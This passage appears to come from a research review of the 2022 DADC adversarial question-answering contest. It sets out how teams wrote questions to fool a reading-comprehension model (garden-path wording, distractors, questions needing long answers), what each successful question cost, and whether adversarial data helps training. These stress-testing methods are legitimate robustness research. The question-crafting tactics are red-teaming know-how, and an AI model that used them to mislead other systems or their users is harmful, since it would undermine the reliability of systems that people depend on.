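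They argue in their defence that language is also generative. People can produce and understand sentences that nobody has used before, and some of what they want to express is subtle or surprising, so a good system should handle more than the average sentence. They add that an annotator writes a question with the passage on the screen, while someone talking to an automated assistant usually has no passage and does not know how the relevant text is worded. That person may well ask where something was at a certain time, or how a 737-200 differs from a 737-200C.

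The practical argument is convincing for some of the attacks. Someone who finds an old ticket from June 1935 might ask where the Opry was playing that month without knowing which dates an encyclopedia gives. The argument is much less convincing for the question about Holly, because a person who wanted to know who called Dion would ask "Who called Dion?" whether or not they had the passage.

The argument from generativity supports only a narrow claim, that a model which fails on rare sentences has not fully learned the language. People can understand sentences that no one will ever say, so on this argument alone, any grammatical question would be fair. Kovatchev and colleagues mostly keep to the narrow claim, calling their questions "a fair target for improving systems". But this doesn't show how often the model will fail in practice.

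Distractors are the hardest attack to reconcile with cooperative conversation. A listener who hears that a belt has sharp boundaries will assume that the speaker had a reason to mention it, and given the passage, the obvious reason is that the belt is narrow. The attack therefore works partly by exploiting an assumption that is useful in ordinary conversation. A reliable system should still check the numbers, but failing on a question with a distractor is more forgivable than failing on a question that simply describes an 80 AU belt.

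Fireworks was less comfortable with its successes. Romero Diaz and colleagues thought many of their questions were unnatural and probably of little use in real situations, and they suggested that annotation platforms should score questions for naturalness. According to the abstract in DADC's programme, Bowman warned at the workshop that adversarial collection can distort the mix of phenomena in a dataset until it no longer represents the intended task. But Bowman also accepted that the method is useful for identifying the conditions under which models fail, which is the aim of the Longhorns catalogue.

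### Human readers and later models

The competition required that a person be able to answer every question correctly, but Kovatchev and colleagues collected no data on whether people could. They predicted that their harder sentences would slow readers in laboratory tests, but that readers would understand them given enough time.

Later experiments support the first half of this. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, gave people sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and asked whether the man had hunted the deer. Participants saw the words one at a time, two per second, and had five seconds to answer. They were right 95.4% of the time on simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0% of the time on questions that targeted the misreading. Random guessing would score 50%, so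 the sentences were misleading people.

Sentence structure was only part of the reason. The 37.0% includes reordered sentences without the garden path, and the plausibility of the misreading had a bigger effect than the word order. People readily assume that a man hunting near a deer is hunting the deer. The researchers counted "no" as correct but conceded that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", so some of the errors are reasonable inferences. Participants also could not reread the sentences. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would have answered the competition's garden-path questions correctly with the text in front of them.

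Later that year, the same researchers tested more recent models in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), using four types of garden-path sentence and three other difficult constructions. On the garden paths, people scored 25.8% under the same time pressure. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 46.8% on them when set to reason only briefly, compared with 93.7% on the other constructions. With more reasoning, its scores on the four garden-path types rose by 29 to 55 percentage points, to an average of nearly 90%. The attack could still cause errors in a leading model in 2025, but mostly when the model did little reasoning.

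More reasoning seems to make distractors more harmful. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added various kinds of unhelpful text to the material given to models. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 without distractions and 85.0 with an unrelated document added. Its score fell to 37.4 when the added text resembled the question, a similarity that had also caused the harm in 2022. Other models lost less on the same questions, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 80.0 to 67.2 and gpt-oss-120b from 85.0 to 64.3. Across all the tests with distractors, accuracy declined as the models' reasoning grew longer, which Lee and colleagues attributed to the models misinterpreting the irrelevant material as they reasoned.

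*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) mixed one passage containing the answer with others that did not, and varied the share of hard distractors among them. It reports that even a small share lowered accuracy across several models and datasets. Both studies put distractors in the reading material, while Longhorns put them in the question. The results are therefore relevant to the same weakness, but neither study repeated the team's attack.

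*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) offers a closer modern parallel to the Golden Globe question. Researchers took questions about recent news and changed a detail, such as who had done something or when. Four leading models answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly. On the altered ones, xAI's Grok 4 scored 70%, while GPT-5 fell to 19%, barely better than guessing among the six options. Accepting the false detail is a worse failure than the 2022 model's answer of Stephen Austin, because a chatbot in everyday use can object that a question rests on a mistake, and the 2022 model had no way to do so.

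## Team Fireworks and the cost of each successful question

Longhorns had the impression that larger groups wrote better questions, but only Team Fireworks published figures by group size. Its three members, Damian Romero Diaz and Magdalena Anioł of the software company Explosion and John Culnan of the University of Arizona, had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. They wrote 49 of their hundred questions alone and 51 in groups, and timed the sessions. Each member also rated, from 0 to 3, how confident they were that each of the hundred questions would fool the model.

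Romero Diaz and colleagues call this a quasi-experiment, because nobody assigned people or passages to the conditions at random. The members lived in different time zones, so the people in a group changed from session to session. All three worked together on only 14 questions.

| Result | Alone | Pairs | Threes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and software agreed that the model failed | 21 | 19 | 5 | 45 |
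| Team and software agreed that the model was right | 22 | 13 | 8 | 43 |
| Only the team thought the model failed | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Only the software recorded a failure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All questions | 49 | 37 | 14 | 100 |

Each question belongs to one row only, so the team counted 55 successes and the software 47. In the two that only the software recorded as successes, a team member had mistakenly highlighted an answer that did not fit the question. The success rate was 53% for people working alone, 62% for pairs and 43% for groups of three by the team's count, and 45%, 54% and 36% by the software's. These figures are from before the expert's check.

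### Errors that the software missed

The ten disputed questions came mainly from the 40% threshold for word-overlap F1. Romero (2022) sent the organisers two examples in *Task 1 false positives* on 30 April, two days before the official round.

One passage reported that the producer Eric Fellner had told the press about a planned sequel to the film *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The team asked what Fellner was working on and highlighted "a sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The model selected only the film's title. All four words of the model's answer appear in the team's seven-word answer, so F1 is 8/11, or 0.73. The software therefore counted the model's answer as correct, even though it named the existing film instead of the sequel.

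The other passage gave the opening hours of a walkway, and the team asked when its eastern side was open to pedestrians only. The team highlighted "5:00 am to 6:00 pm, or 9:00 pm during DST" (daylight saving time), while the model selected "5:00 am to 3:30 pm", the weekday hours when cyclists may also use it. The F1 score is 8/15, or 0.53, which is again enough.

Both questions are flawed, although the model's answers were wrong regardless. In the passage for the first, Fellner was describing the work of another producer, Tim Bevan. The second has two possible answers, because pedestrians also have the walkway to themselves on weekdays after 3:30 pm. Romero warned that the wording was only a paraphrase, so the original questions may have been better.

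Bartolo replied on 5 May, three days into the official round, and agreed that the model had failed. The "MODELFOOLED" label for contesting a result came out of this exchange. Bartolo also promised to look into changing the threshold, but no threshold would have worked well, because a count of shared words doesn't reflect whether a missing word matters. "New York" scores 0.8 against "New York City", so a cut-off of 0.75 would accept that answer and reject both of the errors, but it would also reject "wide belts" for "wide", which scores 0.67. SQuAD's standard scoring ignores "a" and "the". If Dynabench's software did the same, the *Tinker Tailor* answer would also score 0.8, and no cut-off could separate it from "New York".

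The team began to exploit the model's preference for short answers by writing questions that needed long ones. When asked "What is the full location of the plot of this TV show?", the model selected "South Pacific Ocean". The team's answer was "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean". Romero Diaz and colleagues blamed the preference on training with the F1 measure. The training data is a more likely cause, since extractive models normally learn to predict where the reference answer starts and ends, and those answers are short. Bartolo and colleagues report that they average 2.6 words in SQuAD and 3.2 in the hardest part of AdversarialQA.

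This attack depended heavily on the expert's judgment. The two answers about the island have an F1 of 0.5, so the software would have counted the model's answer as correct and the team would have had to contest the result. The DADC Workshop rules also required the shortest span that correctly answers the question. "South Pacific Ocean" is a location, and only the word "full" makes the longer answer necessary, so an expert could reasonably have sided with the model.

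### Person-time and clock time

To compare costs, the team multiplied the length of each session by the number of people in it, added up the sessions for each group size, and divided by the number of successes:

cost per success = Σ (session time × people present) / successes

The result is person-time, the total amount of work. For the successes it used the 45 on which the team and the software agreed.

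| | Alone | Pairs | Threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total person-time | 8 h 58 min | 14 h 40 min | 6 h 9 min |
| Person-time per success | 1,537 s | 2,778 s | 4,424 s |
| Clock time per success | 1,537 s | 1,389 s | 1,475 s |
| Clock time per question | 659 s | 713 s | 527 s |

The two rows of clock time come from dividing the person-time in the team's paper by the number of people present; the paper does not give them itself. A success took 23 to 26 minutes of clock time whether one, two or three people were present. Adding a second person therefore nearly doubled the person-time per success without making successes come much faster. Counting the ten disputed questions as successes lowers the person-time per success by 17% to 19% in every case and does not change the pattern.

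Romero Diaz and colleagues described the increase in person-time per successful question as almost linear and suggested that groups lost time in debate. Most of the increase comes from multiplying by the number of people, so debate can explain little of it. To explain why groups of three were not even slower, they suggested that tired members had submitted questions without fully discussing them. Groups of three spent the least time on each question and had the lowest success rate, which fits this explanation. Elsewhere they wrote that two people were almost as efficient as one, which is true of clock time, but pairs used 1.8 times as much person-time per success.

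The confidence ratings were meant to explain the supposed delay. The team compared the members' ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two people rank the questions in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The correlations were weak to moderate, so the members often disagreed about which questions would fool the model. Longhorns had seen such disagreement as an advantage of groups. Fireworks could have tested this by checking whose confidence best predicted success, or whether an average of the three ratings predicted it better than any one of them, but the paper reports neither check.

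### Experts and crowdworkers

Crowdworkers may have needed longer than 26 minutes for each successful question against the same model. In *Models in the Loop*, a follow-up to the SynQA paper, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers a bonus for each valid question that beat the ELECTRA version, and 1.86% of the crowdworkers' questions did so.

| Writers | Opponent | Time per successful question |
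|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA crowdworkers | RoBERTa trained on SQuAD | At least 137 s, before checking |
| Crowdworkers asking about images | An image question-answering model | About 4 minutes |
| Fireworks, working alone | SynQA | 1,537 s, before checking |
| Crowdworkers in *Models in the Loop* | SynQA, ELECTRA version | 4,863 s, after checking |

Crowdworkers typically spent about a minute on each question. A Fireworks member working alone spent about eleven minutes, but needed less than a third of the crowdworkers' time for each successful question. On these figures, an expert costs less per success if paid up to about three times a crowdworker's hourly rate. The true break-even ratio is probably lower, because an expert's check would remove some of the team's successes, and the team could skip unpromising passages and had practised on the model beforehand.

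The figure for AdversarialQA assumes that workers wrote all five questions allowed per task, in an average of 686 seconds. The figure for images comes from *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), whose annotators needed about five tries per success. Kiela and colleagues had expected costs to rise as models improved, and the roughly 35-fold gap between AdversarialQA and the later crowdworkers fits that expectation. Part of the gap comes from the payment scheme, since AdversarialQA's workers had to keep trying until they beat the model, while the later ones received their basic pay even if they never did. Help with the writing can also reduce the time needed. When a second model suggested both a question and an answer, the crowdworkers' time fell from 4,863 seconds to 668 in the best case.

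### Whether larger groups help

Longhorns (Kovatchev and colleagues) and Fireworks appear to disagree about group size, but both could be right because they were mostly judging different things. Longhorns gave an impression of the share of questions that beat the model, while Fireworks' clearest result concerned the labour behind each success. A group of ten that spends seven and a half minutes on a passage uses 75 minutes of labour. If it writes two questions and 62% of them succeed, each success takes about an hour of work, more than twice what Fireworks needed alone. This is a sensible use of volunteers in a contest limited to 100 questions, but someone buying ten thousand questions would not choose it.

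Neither team has good evidence on how group size affects success rates. Longhorns published no comparison, and its groups may have differed in their members, their passages or their experience of the model. Practice may also have skewed Fireworks' comparison. Leaving out disputed questions, the share of solo questions that beat the model rose from zero in the first session to 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three. In pairs, the share stayed between 57% and 62%, and in the two sessions with three people it was 50% and 33%. One person was doing about as well as two by the last solo session, so the lower overall rate for solo work may only reflect a bad start.

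The samples are also small. Fireworks' 55% has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the margins are 14 points for solo questions, 16 for pairs and 26 for groups of three. The group questions together have a success rate of 57%, four points above solo work, but the margin on that difference is about 20 points. The data are therefore compatible with groups being much better than solo work, much worse or no different.

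Longhorns' 62% is seven points above Fireworks' own count of 55%, a gap well within the margin of error of about 14 points. If the 62% is the software's count, it should be compared with the software's 47% for Fireworks, and that 15-point gap is just larger than its margin of error.

These margins are correct only if every question is an independent trial, which is doubtful when a team writes several about one passage, because questions about an easy passage tend to succeed together. If a team writes four questions per passage and the results within a passage have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6, and a margin of ten points becomes nearly 13. Fireworks also kept no record of the passages it skipped, so nobody can tell how selective each kind of session was.

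A proper test of group size would randomly assign people to work alone or together on the same passages. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) used this design for a different comparison. The study randomly assigned crowdworkers to write with one of two models in the loop or with none, and gave every condition the same passages and base pay. It collected over 150,000 questions, took seven months and cost about $50,000. A test of group size could be much smaller, but it would need nearly 400 independent questions per condition to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 50% and 60%. At Fireworks' pace, writing 400 questions alone and 400 in pairs would take about 230 hours of work, nearly eight times what the team spent on the competition.

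### Topics and tactics

The team also sorted its results by the subject of the passage. The disputed questions count as failures here.

| Topic | Successes | Questions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Literature | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| Music | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Technology | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| TV and movies | 9 | 20 | 45% |
| History | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Video games | 5 | 14 | 36% |
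| Sports | 8 | 23 | 35% |
| Comics | 1 | 3 | 33% |

Romero Diaz and colleagues thought they did better on some topics because they knew more about music, science and technology than about comics, sports and video games, and because they found narrative passages easier to work with than the lists and figures common in writing about sport. They recommended hiring experts for technical passages and leaving general ones to crowdworkers. The advice is plausible, but the table only weakly supports it. The top four topics together had a success rate of 67%, against 38% for the rest, but this gap comes from grouping the topics after seeing the results. All four science questions could have come from a single passage. The team also did not measure how well its members knew each subject, so it could not separate the effect of their knowledge from that of the text's style.

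The model did well on questions whose answer was a name, a date or a short phrase, especially a phrase that came directly after the thing it described. It also did well when the question used synonyms of the passage's words or kept its sentence structure. It often failed on questions that needed a long answer, particularly those that asked "what" and "why" at once, and on questions that drew on separate parts of the passage. A question that asks for a date is much easier than one that gives a date and asks what was true then, so the model's success with dates is consistent with Longhorns' success with temporal reasoning.

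From this experience the team drew up a list of favoured strategies:

- Ask for more information than the model's usual short answer contains, as in the question about the island.
- Change the register, for example by asking as a five-year-old would.
- Ask something that requires understanding the whole paragraph.
- Ask about causes and effects that a reader can infer by common sense.
- Ask about people or things that appear several times in the passage.

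Like Longhorns, Fireworks gave no success rate for any of these. It proposed that annotation platforms let people store their strategies and record how often each one works. Had Dynabench offered this in 2022, both teams could have published their success rates. Fireworks also proposed that members write questions separately, then rank and revise them together. This might keep the variety of a group's ideas without paying everyone to sit through the whole process, but the team did not test it.

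### Long and unnatural questions

The team counted 55 successes but found the model extremely difficult to fool. Many of its successful questions used wording that few people would choose, and some broke the rules of English grammar that limit where a question word can come from. "What did Ann leave because Bob said?" breaks such a rule, though a patient reader can guess what it means.

The team's example of the problem is a question about Buffy, the heroine of a television series. It begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass", followed by another 17 words about how an enemy kills her and her death protects the person the fact is about. A plainer version might be "What did Buffy know about the person she died to protect?" If the model also gets the plain version wrong, the elaborate wording is unnecessary. If it answers correctly, the wording is what confuses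 it, and the original question reveals little about whether it understood the story. The team did not report trying both.

Romero Diaz and colleagues predicted that extractive datasets collected this way would drift towards "long and unnatural examples" as models improved. They thought this was partly because every answer must be a single span, so annotators can complicate only the question. They suggested that the method might be more useful for models that write their own answers, but noted Kiela and colleagues' warning that applying it to those models is not straightforward.

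Earlier data from crowdworkers support only part of this prediction. Bartolo and colleagues had collected AdversarialQA against three increasingly strong models, and the questions stayed about the same length, averaging 9.8, 9.8 and 10.0 words, slightly fewer than SQuAD's 10.3. The questions did become harder for people. When other crowdworkers answered the test questions, their average F1 fell from 78.5 on those written against the weakest model to 76.9 and then 73.7 on those written against the strongest. The questions also shared fewer words with the passage than SQuAD's did, but this doesn't make them unnatural, since people who have not seen a text can't copy its wording.

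However, length is a poor measure of naturalness, and the 2022 model was stronger than any of those three. Fireworks' members were also linguists who had time to practise and knew how to write sentences that a crowdworker would not think of.

The rules did not discourage unnatural questions, because experts could reject a question for ambiguity but not for awkward wording. Besides a naturalness score, Fireworks suggested showing annotators the kinds of question and answer already in the training data, so that they could look for gaps instead of contorting their sentences. The team also suggested training a language model to replace or assist the F1 threshold. This model could learn to distinguish a film from its sequel, but it might also make some of the same mistakes as the model it was judging, and people would still have to check its decisions.

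## The training-data track and what adversarial examples are worth for training

Longhorns and Fireworks wrote their questions for Track 1 and did not have to train a model on them. Track 2 examined how useful such questions are as training data. Without seeing the test, teams had to choose the 10,000 ordinary, adversarial or generated questions that would best train a fixed model.

No team seems to have published an account of a Track 2 entry. Supersamplers may have entered, but a search turned up nothing about its track, method or score.

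Three experiments from before the competition addressed much of the same question, and their results seem to conflict. One found that adversarial questions were excellent training data, another found that they made models worse at most other tasks, and the third found that they were worse training data at first but better later.

### Questions written against three different models

Bartolo and colleagues had already run something close to Track 2 in *Beat the AI*. They collected 12,000 questions each against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and set aside 10,000 from each set for training. BiDAF, the weakest of the three, was an older model without BERT's large-scale pretraining. For comparison, they used 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages, so that neither the number of questions nor the choice of passages could explain a difference. They trained each kind of model on each set ten times,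 with different random seeds.

They tested the results on SQuAD, on the three adversarial test sets and on two datasets from other researchers. One of these was DROP, which requires reasoning such as comparing numbers in a passage and which its creators had also collected with BiDAF in the loop. The other was NaturalQuestions, whose questions people had typed into Google. These are the average F1 scores for RoBERTa:

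| 10,000 training questions | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural-Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

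The questions written against BiDAF were the best training set overall. Training on them lowered RoBERTa's score on SQuAD by 2.8 points but raised its scores on every other test set by between 4 and 18 points. On the hardest test, they were almost as useful as questions written against RoBERTa itself. This suggests that adversarial data can remain useful after its adversary model is out of date, since a much stronger model could still learn from BiDAF's mistakes.

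Some of the improvement on the hardest test requires no adversarial training data. RoBERTa models retrained on all of SQuAD with different seeds averaged 26.7 on questions written against the original model, which had scored 5.9. The annotators had evidently found some errors specific to the original model. But RoBERTa scored 39.9 and 41.0 after training on adversarial questions, well above 26.7, so it must also have learned something general from them.

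The scores on SQuAD fall steadily as the adversary model gets stronger. Bartolo and colleagues suggested that questions written against a strong model are less like ordinary ones. Their counts support this, since the adversarial sets had fewer questions beginning with "when" or "how" than SQuAD, and fewer answers that were dates, names or numbers. A model trained only on these sets therefore sees fewer of the most common kinds of question. Flawed questions may also have lowered the scores. The researchers did not check whether the training questions were answerable, and among the questions they did check, those in the RoBERTa set failed most often. If the training questions had similar flaws, models trained on the RoBERTa set learned from more wrong answers.

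The value of a training set also depended on the model being trained, so a ranking of datasets for one model may be wrong for another. BiDAF learned almost nothing from questions people had written to fool it. After training on them, it scored only 11.6 on new questions of the same kind and 20.9 on SQuAD, compared with 54.3 on SQuAD after training on SQuAD questions.

The ranking of the three adversarial sets changed when the researchers combined each one with their 87,599 ordinary SQuAD training questions. RoBERTa no longer lost performance on SQuAD, scoring between 86.5 and 86.7 compared with 86.3 after training on SQuAD alone. The set written against RoBERTa was now the most useful. Training with it gave a score of 45.9 on the hardest test, compared with 42.4 for the BiDAF set. Training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets raised that score to 52.7. Bartolo and colleagues thought that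 a model trained only on the hardest questions memorises their peculiarities, and that adding many ordinary questions prevents this.

The experiment cannot show that the model in the loop made the adversarial questions more useful, because SQuAD's questions were written four years earlier by different crowdworkers. Bartolo and colleagues screened their annotators by hand, paid them $2.00 for up to five successful questions, and told them to ask hard questions and avoid the passage's words. Annotators selected, paid and instructed in the same way might have written better training questions than SQuAD's even without a model to beat.

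### Assigning writers at random

The randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues removes this uncertainty. One group of crowdworkers wrote questions against BERT, another against ELECTRA and a third with no model. All of them earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage, which was the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Those writing against a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong.

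For each model in the loop, the researchers then built three training sets with the same number of questions per passage. One contained only questions that had fooled the model. Another contained questions chosen at random from everything the same group had written, whether or not they had fooled it. The third contained ordinary questions from the group that had worked without a model. Comparing the sets let the researchers separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding.

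They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on these sets and tested them on AdversarialQA and 12 other question-answering datasets, covering subjects such as news, trivia, biomedicine and school textbooks. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores after training on the sets of about 11,300 questions collected using BERT. "Original" is a set of 23,100 existing questions from NaturalQuestions, and the last column is a simple average of the published scores on the 12 outside datasets.

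| Training data | Hardest part of AdversarialQA | Average of 12 outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.4 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial, chosen at random | 31.6 | 55.6 |
| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 32.2 | 51.0 |
| Original alone | 25.0 | 59.1 |
| Original and ordinary | 27.6 | 61.4 |
| Original and adversarial, chosen at random | 35.2 | 60.3 |
| Original and adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 36.4 | 55.8 |

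The training datasets rank in nearly opposite orders in the two columns. The questions that fooled BERT prepared RoBERTa best for AdversarialQA and worst for the other test datasets. Adding them to the original data lowered its average score on those other datasets by more than three points.

Results varied widely across the outside datasets that make up the average. On SearchQA, whose questions come from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, RoBERTa scored 33.0 after training on ordinary questions and 21.5 after training on the ones that had fooled BERT. On DROP, it scored 38.9 after training on ordinary questions and 46.8 after training on the ones that had fooled BERT. DROP is itself adversarial, so this exception fits the pattern. The losses were larger when BERT was the model trained. It did significantly better on nine of the 12 datasets after training on ordinary questions, and on six of those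 its share of exactly correct answers was more than ten points higher.

Training on the random selection from the adversarial group hurt performance much less than training on the fooling questions, and it worked nearly as well on AdversarialQA. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions, but the sets of fooling questions collected with BERT contain only about 13,600 in total, including those for validation and testing. A project that keeps only the fooling questions therefore discards roughly three quarters of the questions it paid for, and the ones it keeps make a worse training set for general use.

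One reason is that writers stop asking about whatever the model is good at. The validation sets each contain 1,130 questions. The ordinary set has 148 that begin with "when", the random adversarial set has 103 and the fooling set has 50. For "who" questions, the numbers are 220, 182 and 159. In 2022, Longhorns and Fireworks also found that the model they were trying to fool handled simple questions about names and dates well. Avoiding such questions makes sense in a contest, but a model trained on the remaining ones gets few examples with a date as the answer, although people often want to know when something happened.

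Keeping only questions that fool the model can also concentrate bad questions, because a model will usually be marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. The researchers had other workers check about a fifth of the questions and discarded a writer's whole output if at least 20% of the checked ones were faulty. Occasional mistakes by careful writers could remain, as could some questions that broke the rules, such as one that asked for a number one less than the largest number in the passage. The researchers did not measure how much of the gap between the random and fooling sets came from such errors, so inadequate checking may partly explain the poor result for fooling questions.

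The study also covered only one round of writing, against models that never improved, so its result applies to the simplest form of adversarial data collection. It does not show whether many rounds would work better, with the model learning from each round and writers then having to find new weaknesses.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested this with 20 rounds of NLI data collection. Running that many rounds on thousands of passages was too expensive, so they used ten paragraphs from old books on science, biography, history and fiction. The model could improve quickly on so little text, and they hoped this would imitate a much larger project running for years. They also simplified the task to two labels, asking only whether a hypothesis definitely follows from the passage.

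They compared three ways of collecting hypotheses:

- In the ordinary condition, crowdworkers wrote without a model.
- In the static condition, they wrote against a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
- In the dynamic condition, they wrote against the same model at first, but the researchers trained it after each round on everything collected so far.

Each condition produced 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in all. Workers with a model in the loop earned a bonus for each valid example that fooled it. Three other workers then labelled each example to check it. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and the researchers kept the example only if four of the five agreed. This left 7,684 ordinary examples, 7,102 static ones and 6,911 dynamic ones. Unlike Bartolo and colleagues, the researchers kept valid examples that had not fooled the model.

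Examples from the last round show the difference. A worker without a model wrote about the scientist Michael Faraday's family that his mother was named Margaret. A worker facing the updated model wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, which a reader has to work out by counting relatives, and the model got it wrong.

For the test, three of the researchers wrote 680 examples about the ten passages, and five outside specialists wrote another 320. All eight worked without a model in the loop. Fifteen crowdworkers labelled each example, and the researchers removed 21 examples for which too few chose the intended label. Crowdworkers labelled the rest correctly 93.2% of the time.

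After each of the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data scored highest. It then improved little, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy must therefore have been about 79%. The model trained on static data scored between the two. All three pairwise differences were statistically significant.

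The dynamic examples were more varied and more complex. They averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 for the ordinary ones, and used more distinct pairs of words. Their sentence structure became more complex over the rounds, whereas in the other conditions it hardly changed. Their labels were also harder to guess from the hypothesis alone. A model that saw only the hypothesis was correct on 75.4% of the ordinary examples, 69.7% of the dynamic ones and 69.3% of the static ones, so updating the model did not reduce this problem any further. Wallace and colleagues suggested that a model struggles to learn from a small set of varied and difficult examples but benefits once the set is large enough, which would explain why the ordinary data led at first.

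An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so 20 dynamic rounds cost about as much as 40 ordinary ones. The researchers didn't collect the extra 20 ordinary rounds, but ordinary data had stopped producing much improvement, so more of it would probably not have closed the five-point gap. A project that could afford only a few rounds would have done better with ordinary data, which was cheaper and gave better results at that stage.

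The advantage partly carried over to ALBERT, a model that was not used in the collection. ALBERT scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary data and 85.8% after training on the dynamic data. That is 16% fewer errors, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa. The dynamic data therefore covered more than weaknesses specific to RoBERTa, though it suited RoBERTa best.

But the advantage did not extend beyond the ten passages. Wallace and colleagues also tested their models on HANS, which targets models that rely on shared words, and on the part of MultiNLI with unfamiliar kinds of text. The models from all three conditions did about as well as each other and as the original RoBERTa model, which had seen none of the new data.

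Even the result on the ten passages calls for caution. The researchers who wrote most of the test wanted it to be challenging, which may have favoured training data that was also challenging. They confirmed the pattern on a second test, made from examples held out from all three conditions, but two thirds of these examples came from workers who had been trying to beat a model. They also ran each condition only once, with 104 to 121 workers. Their significance tests account for chance differences between test examples but not for the possibility that one group had better writers.

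### Rounds, passages and mixtures

In the talk *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela (2022) described the 20-round result as a virtuous cycle and wondered why anyone would still collect data in the ordinary way if the method produces better data faster. Kiela had worked on both the 20-round study and the randomised one, which together give some reasons to do so. A project might have a small budget or want a model that works on unfamiliar text.

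The long experiment probably ended so differently from the randomised one mainly because it had far more examples per passage. Wallace and colleagues finished with about 700 per passage, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three and Bartolo and colleagues had about four. In the 20-round study, ordinary data still led when there were about 150 checked examples per passage. Reaching 700 per passage on the roughly 2,500 passages in one of the *Beat the AI* training sets would take about 1.7 million examples.

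That figure may overstate what is necessary, since a model can learn a skill such as counting relatives from one passage and use it on another. But the 20-round models did not improve on HANS or MultiNLI, as they should have if skills transferred easily. Ten passages may have been too few to teach general skills, however many examples the researchers collected about them. An experiment with many rounds and many passages would settle this, but none of the three studies had both.

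Mixing adversarial questions into a larger ordinary set gave more consistent results. In both question-answering studies, it avoided most of the damage caused by training on adversarial questions alone, as long as the adversarial questions were not only those that fooled the model. The randomised study's comparison is more convincing because it controls for training-set size. Adding a random selection of adversarial questions to the original data gave RoBERTa 7.6 points more on the hardest part of AdversarialQA than adding the same number of ordinary questions, and 1.1 points less on the outside average. That is a good trade for anyone who expects difficult questions. Adding only the questions that fooled the model raises the gain to 8.8 points but the loss to 5.6.

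In a paper in the workshop's 2022 proceedings, Li and Michael found that mixing also reduces the overconfidence that adversarial training can cause on ambiguous examples.

### What Track 2 would have rewarded

Track 2's test set was the Track 1 questions, which teams had written to fool one particular model. This favours adversarial training data. Judging by the randomised study, a contest scored on hard questions could be won by the dataset that does worst on ordinary ones. Winning would have shown that a team's data was good preparation for Track 1's questions, but not that it was the best set of 10,000 examples for question answering in general.

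However, the test was probably less extreme than AdversarialQA, because Track 1 teams also had to submit their failed attempts. If the organisers kept every valid question, the opponent had answered roughly half of the test questions correctly. Bartolo advised Kovatchev to combine the SQuAD and AdversarialQA development sets as a substitute for the test, which makes sense for such a mixture. But he did not specify the proportions, and these affect which training data looks best.

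The RoBERTa scores from *Beat the AI* give a rough idea of how much. In the first column below, SQuAD counts for half and the three adversarial tests share the other half. In the second, every question in the two development sets counts equally, so SQuAD makes up 78% of the total because its set is larger.

| 10,000 training questions | SQuAD counts for half | SQuAD counts for 78% |
|---|---|---|
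| SQuAD | 59.7 | 72.6 |
| Written against BiDAF | 66.0 | 73.8 |
| Written against BERT | 62.4 | 69.5 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 60.7 | 67.0 |

When the two files are weighted equally, all three adversarial sets beat SQuAD. A team that merged the files instead would have seen little reason to prefer adversarial questions, and good reason to avoid those written against strong models. The questions written against BiDAF rank first either way, so they would have been a sensible starting point for an entry.

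These scores are for RoBERTa, but the organisers planned to train ELECTRA, which gained less from adversarial data in the randomised study. On the hardest part of AdversarialQA, ELECTRA scored 22.7 after training on ordinary questions, 25.9 after training on the random selection of questions written against BERT, and 24.3 after training on the ones that fooled BERT. Questions that crowdworkers wrote against ELECTRA itself were no better for training it than ordinary ones.

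ELECTRA's results also varied more from run to run with the fooling questions, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points over ten runs, compared with 1.1 for the random selection. Track 2 counted the second-best of five runs, which for normally distributed scores is on average about half a standard deviation above the mean. The expected score would then be about 27.1 with the fooling questions and 26.4 with the random selection, reversing their order. A team could therefore have scored higher by keeping only the questions that fooled the model, even though its average run was worse.

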